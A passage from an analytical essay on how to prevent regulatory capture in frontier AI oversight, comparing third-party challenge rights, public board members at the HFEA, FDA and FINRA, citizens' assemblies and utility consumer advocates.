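A third party could prevent the harmful kinds of capture, but it could also end the useful kind, because any one group with the power to sue can end a cooperative arrangement. Suppose a developer voluntarily reports a flaw and fixes it, and a campaign group then sues over a missed paperwork deadline. The developer may say less next time. Courts could reduce this risk by weighing costs. British law has long required some employers to do only what is "reasonably practicable", which excuses a precaution when its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. A court applying a similar test could reject a lawsuit over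 a technicality and still hear one over a real danger.

### Raising the cost of capture

If a third party can expose or undo a regulator's favour to a firm, the firm has to win over the third party too. It might do this with a bribe, or with years of lobbying, research grants or friendly attention.

Suppose a lax approval is worth 100 to a developer, winning over the regulator costs 30, and winning over each public interest group costs 50.

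| Who could challenge the approval | Cost to the developer | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30 | 70 |
| One informed group | 80 | 20 |
| Two informed rival groups | 130 | −30 |
| Two groups with no information | 30 | 70 |

One group makes capture less profitable but does not prevent it. With a second group, the developer would lose money by capturing the regulator. If neither group can tell that the approval was lax, the developer can ignore them both.

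In practice, groups would probably know something. Suppose each has an even chance of discovering the favour and getting the approval overturned, independently of the other. A developer that wins over only the regulator would then keep the approval a quarter of the time, which is worth 25 on average, less than the 30 it spent. If each group's chance were 40 per cent, the developer would keep the approval 36 per cent of the time and make an average profit of 6. The deterrent works only when each group succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. If both groups rely on the same summary from the regulator, they may miss the same things, and the success rate each needs could rise to 70 per cent. Two groups are therefore a much better safeguard when they can examine the evidence separately.

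The groups must also be able to act on what they find. *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020) describes Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, in which a regulator starts with persuasion and can escalate through warning letters and civil penalties to prosecution or the loss of a licence. Persuasion works only if the regulator is willing to use the most severe measures. A captured regulator is unwilling to, but a third party with its own right to go to court could restore the threat.

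This third right needs some adjustment for safety cases. Ayres and Braithwaite were mainly concerned with enforcing laws whose content was already settled. If a regulator has approved a model as "acceptably safe", the developer may have broken no law by releasing it, so a right to sue the developer would achieve little. The third party would instead need a right to appeal against the approval.

A seat in the negotiations might allow a third party to object earlier and more cheaply. In a study of the American wage and price freeze of 1971, Robert Kagan found that people asking for concessions were twice as likely to get an accommodating answer in person as in writing. A developer that meets officials every week has this advantage over a public that can only send letters. Ayres and Braithwaite think that groups gain more from negotiating than from suing, but that officials would not take them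 seriously if they had no right to sue.

### Who watches the third party?

A developer could hire a public interest group's leaders or fund its work. If another body were appointed to watch the group, that body would need watching too. Ayres and Braithwaite rely on competition instead. They borrow from the theory of contestable markets, which holds that even a company with few rivals may keep its prices down if others could easily enter the market. Groups would compete for the right to take part, and each group's members could vote out leaders who had grown too close to the firm.

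Rivals do not need to attend every meeting. In the early 1980s the Australian Federation of Consumer Organisations had representatives on only about fifty committees writing product standards at any one time. It asked to see drafts and minutes from many others, which signalled that it might step in later.

This works only if outsiders can tell when a group has stopped doing its job. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that outsiders could not tell in the production of chemical weapons, where secrecy would prevent them from challenging the judgement of a group with access. The same difficulty arises with the parts of a safety case that explain how a model could help someone make a weapon. A government could give a second group the security clearance to read those parts, but whoever granted the clearances would then control which groups could compete.

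The cost calculation also assumes that the developer must spend something on each group. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that capture can be free, for instance when officials dislike conflict or already believe that what is good for big companies is good for the country. The same could be true of campaigners. If the second group in the example shared the developer's outlook from the start, the total cost would fall from 130 to 80, and capture would again be worthwhile for the developer. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critical reply, objects more broadly that Ayres and Braithwaite do not take the subtle and varied influence of interest groups seriously enough, and that their reforms are therefore unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare.

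Competition between groups is a reasonable safeguard against bribery and job offers, because rivals have an incentive to expose them. It is a weaker safeguard against a shared outlook, unless at least one group comes from outside the circle of people who build and test frontier models.

### Obstruction and compromise

Some groups may be too hostile to firms. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that union leaders can win more votes by losing a dramatic fight than by negotiating a good settlement, and that an environmental group may lose donations if it becomes conciliatory. They think excluding such groups makes this worse. A group that can't see whether a firm is cooperating can't respond to cooperation, so it does best to fight every time. If it also has no influence over results, its leaders can offer supporters only symbolic victories. Ayres and Braithwaite point to the national union federations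 of Australia and Sweden, which had real power and usually preferred to make deals.

They also argue that an extreme position can be a useful counterweight. Suppose the law requires a safety margin of 10, the developer argues for 6, the regulator argues for 10, and they settle on 8. If a group argues for 14 and the outcome falls midway between the two extremes, the result is the required 10. The group would have to ask for more than 18 to move the result further from the legal standard than the original settlement of 8. But the argument depends on the law setting a definite standard. If the law only requires a model to be "acceptably safe", nobody can say where the midpoint should be.

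The evidence on obstruction is mixed. Scholz compared workplace safety enforcement in 34 American states and found it less effective where workers were more involved. However, he measured involvement by how many complaints workers filed, and poor enforcement may itself lead to complaints. Joseph Rees studied safety committees of managers and workers, mostly on construction sites. The committees usually agreed quickly on practical solutions, including some that went beyond the regulations. In serious disputes, managers conceded only what the rules required, and workers sometimes gave in without hearing a reason. Ayres and Braithwaite took this as a sign that weakness might be a bigger problem than zealotry.

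Seidenfeld (2000), in *Empowering Stakeholders*, was more sceptical. He examined three American schemes: negotiated rulemaking, lawsuits in which citizens seek penalties for breaches, and Project XL, an EPA programme. He counted a scheme as truly collaborative only if the participants sought real consensus and every significantly affected group had a representative, and he concluded that none of the three met this standard. He thought collaboration could succeed only on local issues, among groups willing to cooperate, and where mainstream beneficiaries could exclude fringe groups with an interest in subverting the process.

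Excluding fringe groups would undermine the competition that Ayres and Braithwaite rely on, because one of them may be the only group the developer has not won over. In the cost example, excluding one of the two rivals would make capture profitable again. But admitting every group that asked might make it impossible to finish a review. One compromise would be to limit the number of seats and reopen the competition for them every few years.

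Seidenfeld's criticism is most damaging to schemes that require participants to agree. In a safety-case review, a third party would not need to reach a consensus with the developer, because it could present evidence and appeal while the regulator made the decision. Relations between the parties would still matter. *Collaborative Governance in Theory and Practice*, a review of 137 cases in many fields, found that the parties' history of conflict or cooperation and their incentives to take part influenced success. The same rights might therefore work well with one developer and badly with another.

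### Expertise

Most public interest groups could not tell whether a test had brought out everything a model can do. Ayres and Braithwaite warn that tripartism will fail where the weaker party has neither power nor information, and they would have the state pay for technically competent consultants to help these groups. They think consumer representatives are unlikely to have as much influence as industry experts on a technical committee, even with this help. They suggest that public interest groups aim, more modestly, to become credible watchdogs.

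People outside an industry sometimes know things that its experts do not. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of a nursing home that agrees with its inspector to stop serving cold food. The inspector returns a year later, but the residents will know within a week whether the food is hot. The security staff of a group of hospitals might know that they need months to repair a software flaw, when a developer's safety case assumes days. This knowledge could change the outcome of a review, but to judge whether the developer had tested the model properly, a public representative would also need paid experts and access to the model or its test records. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, too, opposed advocates improve a decision only if both can find evidence.

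### Who chose the representative?

Nobody elects a public interest group to speak for the country. Regulators are unelected too, but ministers or legislators can usually replace their leaders. Ayres and Braithwaite would keep elected legislators in charge of how much discretion regulators have. They also mention two ways citizens could influence which groups take part. Political parties could name their preferred groups in their election programmes, or each citizen could receive a voucher to direct a little public money to a group they choose.

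How much power the third party has also matters. Susskind, in *Building Consensus*, writes that an agency cannot give an ad hoc assembly the authority to set standards case by case, though it can ask selected stakeholders for a proposal. If so, a regulator would be able to let a public interest group argue against a safety case, but not give it the final say.

Choosing groups with many members would not necessarily solve the problem. Seifter's *Second-Order Participation in Administrative Law* finds that interest groups are rarely transparent and that the most effective lobbyists tend to involve their members less or have no members. Ayres and Braithwaite would deny a formal role to groups that are not democratically run. That would make the chosen group easier to hold to account, but it might exclude some small expert organisations that are good at finding flaws.

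Even a democratic group speaks for only some people, so Ayres and Braithwaite want the third party to be the group best able to contest a decision, whether or not it represents the whole public. They suggest that car rental companies might be well placed to press for better cars, and flour millers to challenge an arrangement that keeps wheat prices high. An association of hospitals could play a similar part in a review of a model's hacking abilities, although it might not address harm to schools or to people in other countries.

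Some interests have no organised group behind them. Levine, in *Problems with “Stakeholders”*, doubts that a lobby would ever form to represent the health-policy interests of people who eat. He adds that representatives often arrive with instructions from their organisations, so they can bargain but not change their minds. Two rival groups could also disagree about jobs while both overlook the risk of an engineered epidemic. A legislature could legally require a representative to consider everyone at risk, but the representative would still have to decide whose concerns to press hardest.

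Later research on responsive regulation does little to settle these questions. Braithwaite's web page *Responsive Regulation* points to more than 100 working papers from a centre that studies the tax system, many of them based on qualitative evaluations. Tax is one of the hardest fields in which to apply tripartism because, as Ayres and Braithwaite noted, it has no obvious group to act as the third party. Evidence that taxpayers respond well to persuasion backed by penalties would not show that a third party prevents capture.

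### The case for relying on an expert regulator

A government could instead spend the money on the regulator. It could pay officials nearly as much as the developers pay their staff, bar them from joining companies they had reviewed, and have a second team check important decisions. A legislative committee could question the regulator's leaders and examine secret evidence in private. This approach continues an older American view of regulation. Seidenfeld writes that since the New Deal of the 1930s, government's role has been to use informed discretion to pursue some conception of the public interest, whereas advocates of collaboration would have it facilitate agreements between interested groups.

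If such measures raised the cost of winning over the regulator from 30 to more than 100, the lax approval in the example would not be worth buying, and no third party would be needed. Without a third party, the public would know whom to blame for a bad decision, fewer people would handle dangerous information, and reviews would probably be faster. The regulator could also keep the advantages of working closely with developers. Reiss (2012) notes that some of the literature on capture is more optimistic, and Ayres and Braithwaite themselves think that some sympathy for firms is useful.

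More litigation might not improve matters either. Elhauge (1991) argued in *Does Interest Group Theory Justify More Intrusive Judicial Review* that interest group theory does not show litigation to be less defective than politics. He was responding to scholars who thought the influence of interest groups justified stricter review by the courts. A developer with better lawyers could have an advantage in court as well as with the regulator, and could use any new right of appeal to challenge the regulator's refusal.

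The expert regulator's main weakness is that the legislature depends on it for information, as in Laffont and Tirole's model. A regulator that has come to share a developer's outlook may not see its decisions as favours to report, and higher salaries would not correct that. Legislators may also want the investment that a quick approval would bring. A third party with access to the evidence could tell them about a disputed judgement that the regulator left out of its summary.

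The choice also depends on how capable the regulator already is. If the regulator knows only what the developer has told it, a third party would learn little from seeing everything the regulator has. Where a regulator can't yet test a frontier model independently, funding its own experts would probably do more good at first than adding a third party with access to its files. Once the regulator can run its own tests, its files would contain evidence that the developer did not choose, which a third party could use to check the developer's account.

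## Public members on regulators' boards and committees

A public member sits on a regulator's board or one of its committees. A public member on a panel reviewing a safety case would normally get the same papers as the other members, without needing a separate right to see them. Many public members can also vote, whereas an outside group can only argue its case and perhaps appeal. In return, public members usually have to keep the papers confidential, and they share responsibility for decisions they argued against.

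Regulators of fertility treatment, medicines and securities have long had public members on their boards or committees. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) licenses fertility clinics and embryo research in the United Kingdom. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes advice on new medicines from committees of outsiders. FINRA, the American brokerage regulator that Demis Hassabis wants to use as a model for AI regulation, has public governors on its board.

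| Choice | HFEA | FDA drug committees | FINRA's present board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public seats | A majority, including the chair and deputy chair | Usually one consumer representative | 12, against 10 for industry and one for the chief executive |
| Vote | Yes | Yes, but the committee only advises | Yes |
| Who chooses them | The health secretary | The FDA, after consumer groups recommend candidates | The board, from candidates put forward by its Nominating Committee |
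| Who may serve | People who have never been doctors, worked with embryos or funded such work | Technically qualified people identified with consumer interests | People with no material business ties to brokers |
| Length of term | Up to three years at a time | Up to four years | Three years, generally no more than two terms in a row |
| Removal | By the health secretary, for long absence or unfitness | By the FDA, for good cause | By the other governors, if the member no longer qualifies for the seat |

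### What a seat is worth

Suppose a panel of nine decides by simple majority whether to accept a safety case that it ought to reject. Each ordinary member has a 20 per cent chance of voting against it, independently of the others, while public members always vote against it. With no public members, the panel would reject the case about 2 per cent of the time. Replacing one ordinary member with a public member would raise this to about 6 per cent, replacing two to 15 per cent, three to 34 per cent and four to 67 per cent.

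But ordinary members who have the same training and read the same papers may not vote independently. If they always voted together, the panel would reject the case 20 per cent of the time whether it had one public member or four. A fifth would give the public members a majority and let them decide every vote. A public majority is therefore most valuable where the other members share an outlook, which is also where cultural capture is most likely.

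A public member without a vote can still change someone's mind by asking a question. If the regulator has to publish dissents, a non-voting member who can write one may achieve more than a voting member who loses 8–1 in private. Legislators and journalists can learn from a published dissent that someone who saw the evidence disagreed, and they can examine that person's reasons.

Whoever appoints the public members can weaken public representation. A minister who wants AI investment could choose members who want it too. Organisations could instead nominate members, much as ministers consult employers' groups and unions before making appointments to Britain's workplace safety board. But the organisations may then expect their nominees to follow instructions.

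Eligibility rules determine which part of the public a member comes from. The Federation of American Scientists has published a proposal for representatives of "decision subjects", the people about whom an AI system makes decisions. This category suits a system that ranks job applicants but is harder to apply to a frontier model, which could help someone engineer an epidemic that kills people no AI system had ever assessed.

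Long terms let members learn the subject but also give them time to grow close to the people they regulate. If a regulator reviewed four models a year, a member serving three years would see 12 safety cases and could notice if the standard of evidence was slipping. A member who hoped for a second term would have a reason not to annoy whoever decides on reappointment. A single, longer term would remove that incentive, provided nobody could dismiss the member for being difficult.

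It is hard to write grounds for dismissal that officials can't misuse. The FDA's rules, for example, allow the agency to remove a committee member for poor attendance or for a demonstrated bias that interferes with objective advice. A regulator needs some way to remove a member who ignores the evidence, but an official could also describe a persistent consumer advocate as biased. It would be safer to let a court or a legislative committee decide whether to remove a member.

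### A lay majority in fertility regulation

In 1984 a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that Britain create a licensing authority for fertility treatment and embryo research, with substantial lay membership and a lay chair. Parliament followed this advice in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990. Under the Act, the chair and deputy chair must never have been registered doctors, been concerned with keeping or using eggs, sperm or embryos outside the body, or been directly concerned with commissioning or funding research involving such keeping or use. At least a third but fewer than half of the other members must come from these groups.

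On a board of 14, insiders would fill four or five of the 12 seats other than the chair and deputy chair, so the board would always have expertise but nine or ten of its members would be lay people. The Act does not require lay members to represent anyone. A person counts as lay solely because they have not done certain things, and lay members have included lawyers, academics and a bishop.

The HFEA's decisions about "saviour siblings" in the early 2000s illustrate what a lay majority has to decide. The Hashmi family, whose son had an inherited blood disorder, wanted to select an embryo that was free of the disease and could become a tissue donor for him. The HFEA allowed this. In 2002 it refused the Whitaker family, whose son's blood disorder did not appear to be inherited. The laboratory would have removed cells from the embryos in much the same way for both families, but testing the Whitakers'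 embryos would have benefited only the existing child.

The HFEA reasoned that removing cells might harm the embryo and that only a benefit to the future child could justify the risk. It changed its policy in 2004, after reviewing evidence that had found no increased risk from the procedure. Embryologists could tell the members how often the procedure caused harm, but the members could not rely on embryology alone to decide who needed to benefit before any risk was acceptable.

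The HFEA separated evidence from judgement more formally when it considered mitochondrial donation, a treatment that uses part of a donor's egg to prevent some inherited diseases. It convened a panel of scientists, who reviewed the treatment's safety four times between 2011 and 2016. Parliament legalised the treatment in 2015. The HFEA approved its cautious use in December 2016, and a committee of HFEA members considers each patient's case.

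An AI regulator could work similarly, with specialists estimating how much a model would help someone make a weapon and a mainly lay panel deciding whether the risk was acceptable. But the lay members would depend on the specialists to find the risks. Fertility medicine has many experts in universities and public hospitals who do not work for the clinic under review, while frontier AI has few such outsiders. Even a panel with a lay majority independent of the industry might therefore have only the industry's account of the facts.

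It is also unclear how much the HFEA's lay majority has changed its decisions. Britain has never run the same regulator with a professional majority, and members who disagree about a treatment do not necessarily split into doctors and everyone else. The HFEA is some evidence that an industry can fund a regulator without controlling who sits on it, because clinics' fees provide most of its income but clinics do not choose its members.

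### Consumers, patients and industry at the FDA

When the FDA is unsure about a new medicine, it can ask an advisory committee to discuss the evidence in public and vote. Most members are doctors, statisticians or other specialists. A drug committee may also include a voting member identified with consumer interests and a nonvoting industry representative.

Consumer and industry representatives have the same voting rights on some FDA committees and different rights on others. On medical device panels, federal law makes both non-voting members. The committee on tobacco products has nine voting members, one of whom represents the general public, and three non-voting members who represent manufacturers and growers.

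Denying industry a vote makes sense when the company seeking approval already presents its evidence to the committee. A nonvoting industry member can still explain how firms normally run a trial or make a product. The law governing drug panels also requires this member to represent interests that the matter does not directly affect. Such a member would be hard to find in frontier AI, where nearly every other developer competes with the company under review and would like to see its unreleased model.

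Industry has more control than consumers do over who represents it on FDA committees. Industry organisations confer and choose their own member, and the FDA steps in only if they can't agree within 60 days. Consumer organisations recommend candidates, but the FDA chooses the member. Consumer members of drug committees must also be technically qualified, so an experienced campaigner with no scientific background may not be eligible.

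The FDA also recruits patient representatives, who have lived with a disease or cared for someone who has it. They may see risk differently from consumer representatives. Someone with an incurable cancer might accept a dangerous drug for a small chance of a longer life, while a consumer representative might worry more about the thousands of people who would take it without benefiting.

A patient representative on a committee does not always side with the patients who come to speak. In 2007 an FDA committee voted 5–4 against approving the cancer drug Avastin for advanced breast cancer, but the agency approved it the next year on the condition of further trials. Those trials found less benefit than the original trial had, and no evidence that patients lived longer. At a hearing in June 2011, women who believed Avastin was keeping them alive asked the FDA not to withdraw its approval. All six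 voting members, including the patient representative, voted to withdraw it, and the FDA did so that November.

The patient representative may have judged the evidence well, or she may have come to think like the five specialists beside her, and one vote on one drug isn't enough to tell which. A researcher would need a few hundred votes by patient or consumer members to detect reliably that, say, they favoured approval 60 per cent of the time and specialists 70 per cent. There are too few frontier AI models for such a study. An AI regulator would learn more by having members explain their votes in writing, which would show whether the public member had raised anything the others missed.

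The FDA can also overrule a committee. In November 2020, 10 of 11 voting members said that the evidence did not show that aducanumab was effective against Alzheimer's disease, and the other was uncertain. The agency approved the drug seven months later, and three of the committee's members resigned. Because the vote was public, the public could see that the FDA had gone against its advisers. If a committee on AI safety cases were secret, the public would not know when the regulator had overruled it, and the committee would have less influence.

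### How FINRA acquired its public majority

FINRA's predecessor was the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which owned the Nasdaq stock market and also regulated the dealers who traded on it. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths for 70 of 100 heavily traded companies, although shares then traded in eighths of a dollar.

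This made trading more expensive. If dealers used only even eighths, the smallest possible gap between their buying and selling prices was 25 cents a share instead of 12.5 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose at least $250 instead of $125.

The SEC, which supervised NASD, concluded its own case against the association on 8 August 1996. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) summarises the SEC's findings that NASD had not adequately enforced certain rules or investigated breaches of them, and that Nasdaq's market makers, the dealers who quote prices, had exercised undue influence over NASD's regulatory work.

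The SEC's order contained 14 undertakings. One required substantial independent public and non-industry representation in NASD's governance. Another preserved an internal audit department that reported to a committee with a public and non-industry majority. NASD sold its stake in Nasdaq in 2006 and merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange in 2007 to form FINRA.

Public members hold a narrow majority on FINRA's board. FINRA lists 12 seats for public members, 10 for industry and one for its chief executive (though it gives the total as 22, not 23). If the public governors vote together, they can win even when the chief executive sides with industry. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors (three for small firms, one for mid-sized firms and three for large firms), according to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026). Investors have no equivalent vote, and the board,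 including its industry governors, appoints the public governors.

Some critics think the securities industry already has too much power at FINRA. Before the latest proposal, Stoltmann and Edwards argued in *FINRA Governance Review* that FINRA's governance allowed the industry "to exert substantial control" over it. They wrote the review for an association of lawyers who represent investors in claims against brokerage firms and therefore have an interest in stricter regulation.

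### The proposal for an industry majority

On 2 November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to approve a board with an industry majority. The board would shrink to between 13 and 20 members, and industry governors would outnumber public governors by one or two. Bureaucracy Times reports that public governors would hold about 41.7 to 47.4 per cent of the combined public and industry seats. Excluding the chief executive, public governors would hold five of 12 seats on the smallest board (41.7 per cent) and nine of 19 on the largest (47.4 per cent).

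The chief executive's vote would then matter more. On the smallest board, seven industry governors voting together would defeat the five public governors and the chief executive. On the largest, the ten industry governors would tie with the nine public governors and the chief executive. Public governors could no longer win any vote without the support of at least one industry governor, unless someone was absent or abstained.

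Industry could also gain a majority on the executive, finance, regulatory policy and nominations committees. The change to the nominations committee may matter more than the loss of a few board seats. That committee proposes the candidates for public governor, so industry would have the main say in choosing the public's representatives as well as its own. The audit committee would keep its public majority and public chair.

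FINRA also wants to let governors serve for nine consecutive years instead of six. Public governors could benefit more than industry governors, because they start with less knowledge of the business. The change would also give both groups more time to get comfortable with each other.

FINRA argues that a smaller board would be more efficient, that firms of different sizes and business models would be better represented, and that the board could draw more effectively on industry expertise. It says the sale of Nasdaq ended the conflicts of interest that helped prompt the 1996 order. Professional staff now control enforcement decisions, FINRA adds, and member firms take no part in judging disciplinary cases. Internal audits and the SEC's supervision would continue.

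The sale removed one conflict, since FINRA no longer earns money from the market it oversees. But the SEC also objected in 1996 to regulated firms' influence over the regulator, and the firms FINRA oversees today still have a reason to want lenient rules. Professional staff may decide individual cases independently and still work for a board that sets their priorities and budget.

The SEC's supervision did not prevent the failures at NASD either. The Cato Institute says that Congress had expanded the SEC's authority over self-regulatory organisations in 1975, after gaps in their performance became apparent. The SEC gained wider powers to review their rules and disciplinary decisions, change those rules and enforce federal law directly. It had held these powers for about two decades when Christie and Schultz noticed the missing odd eighths. The SEC then added public representation as a further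 safeguard.

The SEC published notice of the proposal on 10 November and had not announced a decision when Bureaucracy Times reported on it on 23 November. Federal law normally gives the SEC 45 days from publication to decide and lets it extend that to 90, though formal proceedings can take longer. FINRA has separately applied for relief from the part of the 1996 order that governs the composition of its board and committees, so the public majority could survive if the SEC refused either request.

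### Copying FINRA for artificial intelligence

Hassabis published his plan for a FINRA-style AI body in July, less than four months before FINRA asked to abandon its public majority. Whether public governors could control the AI body's board would therefore depend on whether it copied the board FINRA had in July or the one it later proposed. Hassabis' board would include independent experts and representatives of open AI developers, who let anyone download and modify their models, according to Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l’IA* (2026). The open AI representatives would still come from the industry.

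Critics of self-regulation doubt that better board rules would be enough. Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said self-regulation would necessarily create conflicts of interest (Fortune, 2026). Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, thinks self-regulatory organisations can play a narrow role in governing AI but cannot replace public oversight. He makes this argument in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026), published by the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive American think tank.

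FINRA's history mostly supports Steele, since the SEC imposed public representation after NASD failed. An AI body that reported to nobody could promise a public majority and later vote to abolish it, whereas FINRA would have to ask the SEC first. On present plans, the standards authority planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would report to nobody.

A technical committee with a narrow role might maintain shared tests or pass on reports of security flaws, while a public authority decides how much risk is acceptable. But the choice of tests can determine which risks people notice. A public member of the committee could tell the authority when a choice that seems technical is really about acceptable risk.

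Wilkins (2026), in *Fear Itself*, also for the Roosevelt Institute, calls for workers and civil society to take part in decisions. If unions or consumer groups chose their own members, the board could not filter out awkward candidates, as FINRA's nominations committee can. However, people outside those organisations would still have no say.

### Choosing members by lot

One way to avoid nomination is to choose people at random (sortition), as courts choose juries. The political theorist Hélène Landemore has proposed a citizens' assembly on the pace of frontier AI, and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier has proposed a council of 100.

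The organisers of a citizens' assembly typically send invitations to thousands of randomly chosen households. They hold a lottery among the people who accept, weighted so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, region, education and sometimes opinion. The members, who are paid for their time, hear from experts and campaigners, discuss the evidence in small groups with trained facilitators, and vote on recommendations.

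A group of 100 can reflect the population much better than a typical board. If 55 per cent of the public would oppose faster development after hearing the arguments, a majority of a purely random group of 100 would oppose it about 82 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for a group of 12. Even a group of 100 can leave out small minorities. A minority that makes up 1 per cent of the population would have no member in about 37 per cent of random groups of 100, and in 89 per cent of groups of 12.

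People who accept an invitation to take part are not a random sample. For the United Kingdom's climate assembly in 2020, the organisers wrote to 30,000 households, and about 1,700 people volunteered for roughly 110 places. Weighting can correct for graduates being more likely to reply, but it can't fully correct for differences between people who want to spend several weekends discussing policy and people who don't.

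The best-known citizens' assembly to consider a divisive moral question is Ireland's, which ran from 2016 to 2018. Its 99 members, chaired by a judge, spent five weekends on abortion. In the final ballots, 64 per cent supported making it lawful without restriction as to reason. In a 2018 referendum, 66 per cent of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. The votes show that randomly chosen people could handle a subject that politicians had avoided for years, and reach a conclusion that most voters were prepared to accept. The similar percentages don't prove that the assembly represented the country, because the two votes were on different questions.

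### Random selection compared with appointment

Developers would find it harder to cultivate people chosen by lot than members of a regulator's board. They could spend years getting to know the dozen or so people likely to join a board, but nobody knows who will sit on an assembly until shortly before it meets. Most assembly members will also return to unrelated jobs, so a future career at a developer is a weak temptation.

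The organisers would become more attractive targets instead, because they choose the question, the briefing papers and the speakers. If most of the experts briefing an assembly on frontier AI had worked for developers, the assembly could reach the developers' conclusions without anyone having influenced individual members. A steering group with equal numbers of critics and supporters of rapid development could approve the materials, but whoever appointed the group could also be a target.

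Random selection can also fail when recruiters don't follow the procedure. Ireland's assembly had to drop seven replacement members in 2018 after it emerged that a recruiter for the polling company had found them through acquaintances. An independent body would need to check how the organisers ran the lottery.

Appointed members can be chosen for their expertise, which is a clear advantage over random selection. Five weekends may be enough for randomly chosen people to discuss whether a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of disaster is acceptable, but not to find a flaw in a long technical argument that the chance is that low. It would also be difficult to get 100 randomly chosen people security clearance to read about a model's ability to help make weapons. Those who failed or refused the checks would probably differ politically from those who passed, so the vetted group would be less representative.

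Appointed members can also draw on earlier cases. If a developer promises a test in one safety case, a member who saw the promise can ask about it in the next, whereas an assembly normally disbands after reporting. France's climate convention, made up of 150 citizens chosen by lot, did reconvene in 2021 to assess the government's response to its proposals. Its members gave the government an average mark of 3.3 out of 10, but had no power to reverse the changes ministers had made.

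The German-speaking community of Belgium has had a partial solution since 2019: a permanent council of 24 citizens, chosen by lot from people who have served in earlier assemblies. Members serve for 18 months, and a third of them leave every six months, so most of the council always has some experience. The council decides what new assemblies will discuss and follows up their recommendations with politicians.

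An AI regulator could combine both methods of selection. A citizens' assembly might meet every two years to recommend which harms should count and how much risk is acceptable, using information the regulator can make public. A panel of appointed members, mostly from outside the industry, could then see the secret evidence and apply those recommendations to particular safety cases. If the panel approved a model that exceeded the assembly's limit, it would have to publish its reasons. A smaller council like Belgium's could question the panel about those reasons, even if some of the evidence had to stay secret.

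## Independent public advocates

A public advocate is a separate statutory body that argues the public's case before a regulator, much as a lawyer argues for a client in court. It has no vote on the regulator's decisions, so it shares no responsibility for them and can criticise them afterwards. Most American states have such an office for matters involving electricity, gas, water and telephone companies.

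These companies, or utilities, are often local monopolies, and a state commission sets their prices. Fuel costs rose steeply during the 1970s, utilities asked for large price increases, and many people began to suspect that the commissions favoured the companies. *Public Utilities Commissions and Consumer Advocates*, a guide from the National Council on Electricity Policy, explains that legislatures created advocates because the commissions' decisions greatly affected individual customers, who could not realistically take part in such complex proceedings.

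### How an advocate contests a price increase

In a rate case, a commission works out how much a utility needs to cover its reasonable costs and give shareholders a fair return, then divides that amount among households, businesses and industry. A case starts when the utility asks for an increase or the commission orders a review. In Florida, the Office of Public Counsel, which the state set up in 1974, can also press the commission to open one.

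A public advocate can join a case before the utility commission without asking permission. *Consumer capture of regulatory institutions* (Holburn and Vanden Bergh, 2006) explains that other consumer groups may have to spend money persuading the commission to admit them, which leaves them less for the case itself. Once it has joined a case, Florida's Public Counsel, for example, can demand documents from the utility and read any commission file that is open to the other parties' lawyers.

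Next the advocate hires experts to study the documents and file written testimony. In 2006, for example, the Illinois utility Commonwealth Edison asked for a return on equity (the yearly profit on shareholders' investment) of 11 per cent. The state's Citizens Utility Board hired an expert who used a different valuation method and argued for much less. The commission did not adopt the expert's figure, but it allowed only 10.045 per cent, slightly below the 10.19 per cent its own staff had recommended.

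In Florida the hearing usually takes place about five months after the case begins, and lawyers for each side cross-examine the other side's witnesses. Serious settlement talks tend to start in the fourth month, once everyone has seen the written testimony. The law bars commissioners from these talks, though their staff may attend. The commission must approve any settlement before it takes effect.

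An advocate who loses can appeal. Commissioners must have a reasonable basis in the evidence for their decisions, and a court can overturn an arbitrary one. But judges often defer to the commission. In June 2026 Florida's supreme court voted 4–2 to reject the Public Counsel's appeal over how a gas company accounts for depreciation, as Rohrer reported in *Florida Supreme Court upholds gas utility's rate hike* (2026). One dissenting judge found it "concerning" that the commission had ignored its own staff's analysis.

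These powers come close to the three rights that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted for public interest groups. In the early 2000s, Florida's advocate exercised them with about 15 staff and $2.5 million a year, while the commission had 386 posts and $27 million (Littlechild 2006, *Stipulations, the Consumer Advocate and Utility Regulation in Florida*).

### Do advocates lower prices?

*The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2013) compares the returns that commissions allowed electric utilities in American states with and without a consumer advocate. It covers all 1,349 major rate reviews between 1980 and 2007. Utilities usually choose when to ask for an increase, so the cases that reach a commission are not a random sample. The paper therefore adjusts the comparison for the estimated likelihood of a review in each year. It also controls for permanent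 differences between states and for fuel costs, interest rates, party control and other influences.

Commissions allowed utilities a return about 0.45 percentage points lower when there was an advocate (the average return was 13.5 per cent). For the average utility in 2007, this reduced annual operating income by $7.9 million, or 3.7 per cent, and a household's annual bill by about $6. Utilities were also 14 percentage points less likely to have a review in a given year. Fremeth and colleagues think utilities put off requests that an advocate would contest.

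Households gained much more, about $42 a year, because commissions shifted costs onto business and industrial customers. If this estimate is right, advocates mainly moved money between groups of customers and took relatively little from the companies. But the estimate covers only 1990 to 2007, when just three states created an advocate, and Fremeth and colleagues urge caution about it.

### Why some states created advocates

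States that create an advocate may already be tougher on utilities. Holburn and Vanden Bergh studied 46 states from 1970 to 1995, during which 31 of them passed a law creating an advocate. They estimated that an otherwise average state's chance of passing one in a given year rose from 2.6 per cent to 10.9 per cent if Democrats controlled both the legislature and the governor's office. Among those Democratic governments, the chance ranged from 20 per cent for those with the weakest prospects of re-election to less than 1 per cent for those with the strongest.

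Holburn and Vanden Bergh concluded that governments that feared losing office used advocates to protect consumer-friendly policies from their successors. A government with that aim might also appoint commissioners who sympathised with consumers, in which case utilities' returns would fall even if the advocate did nothing.

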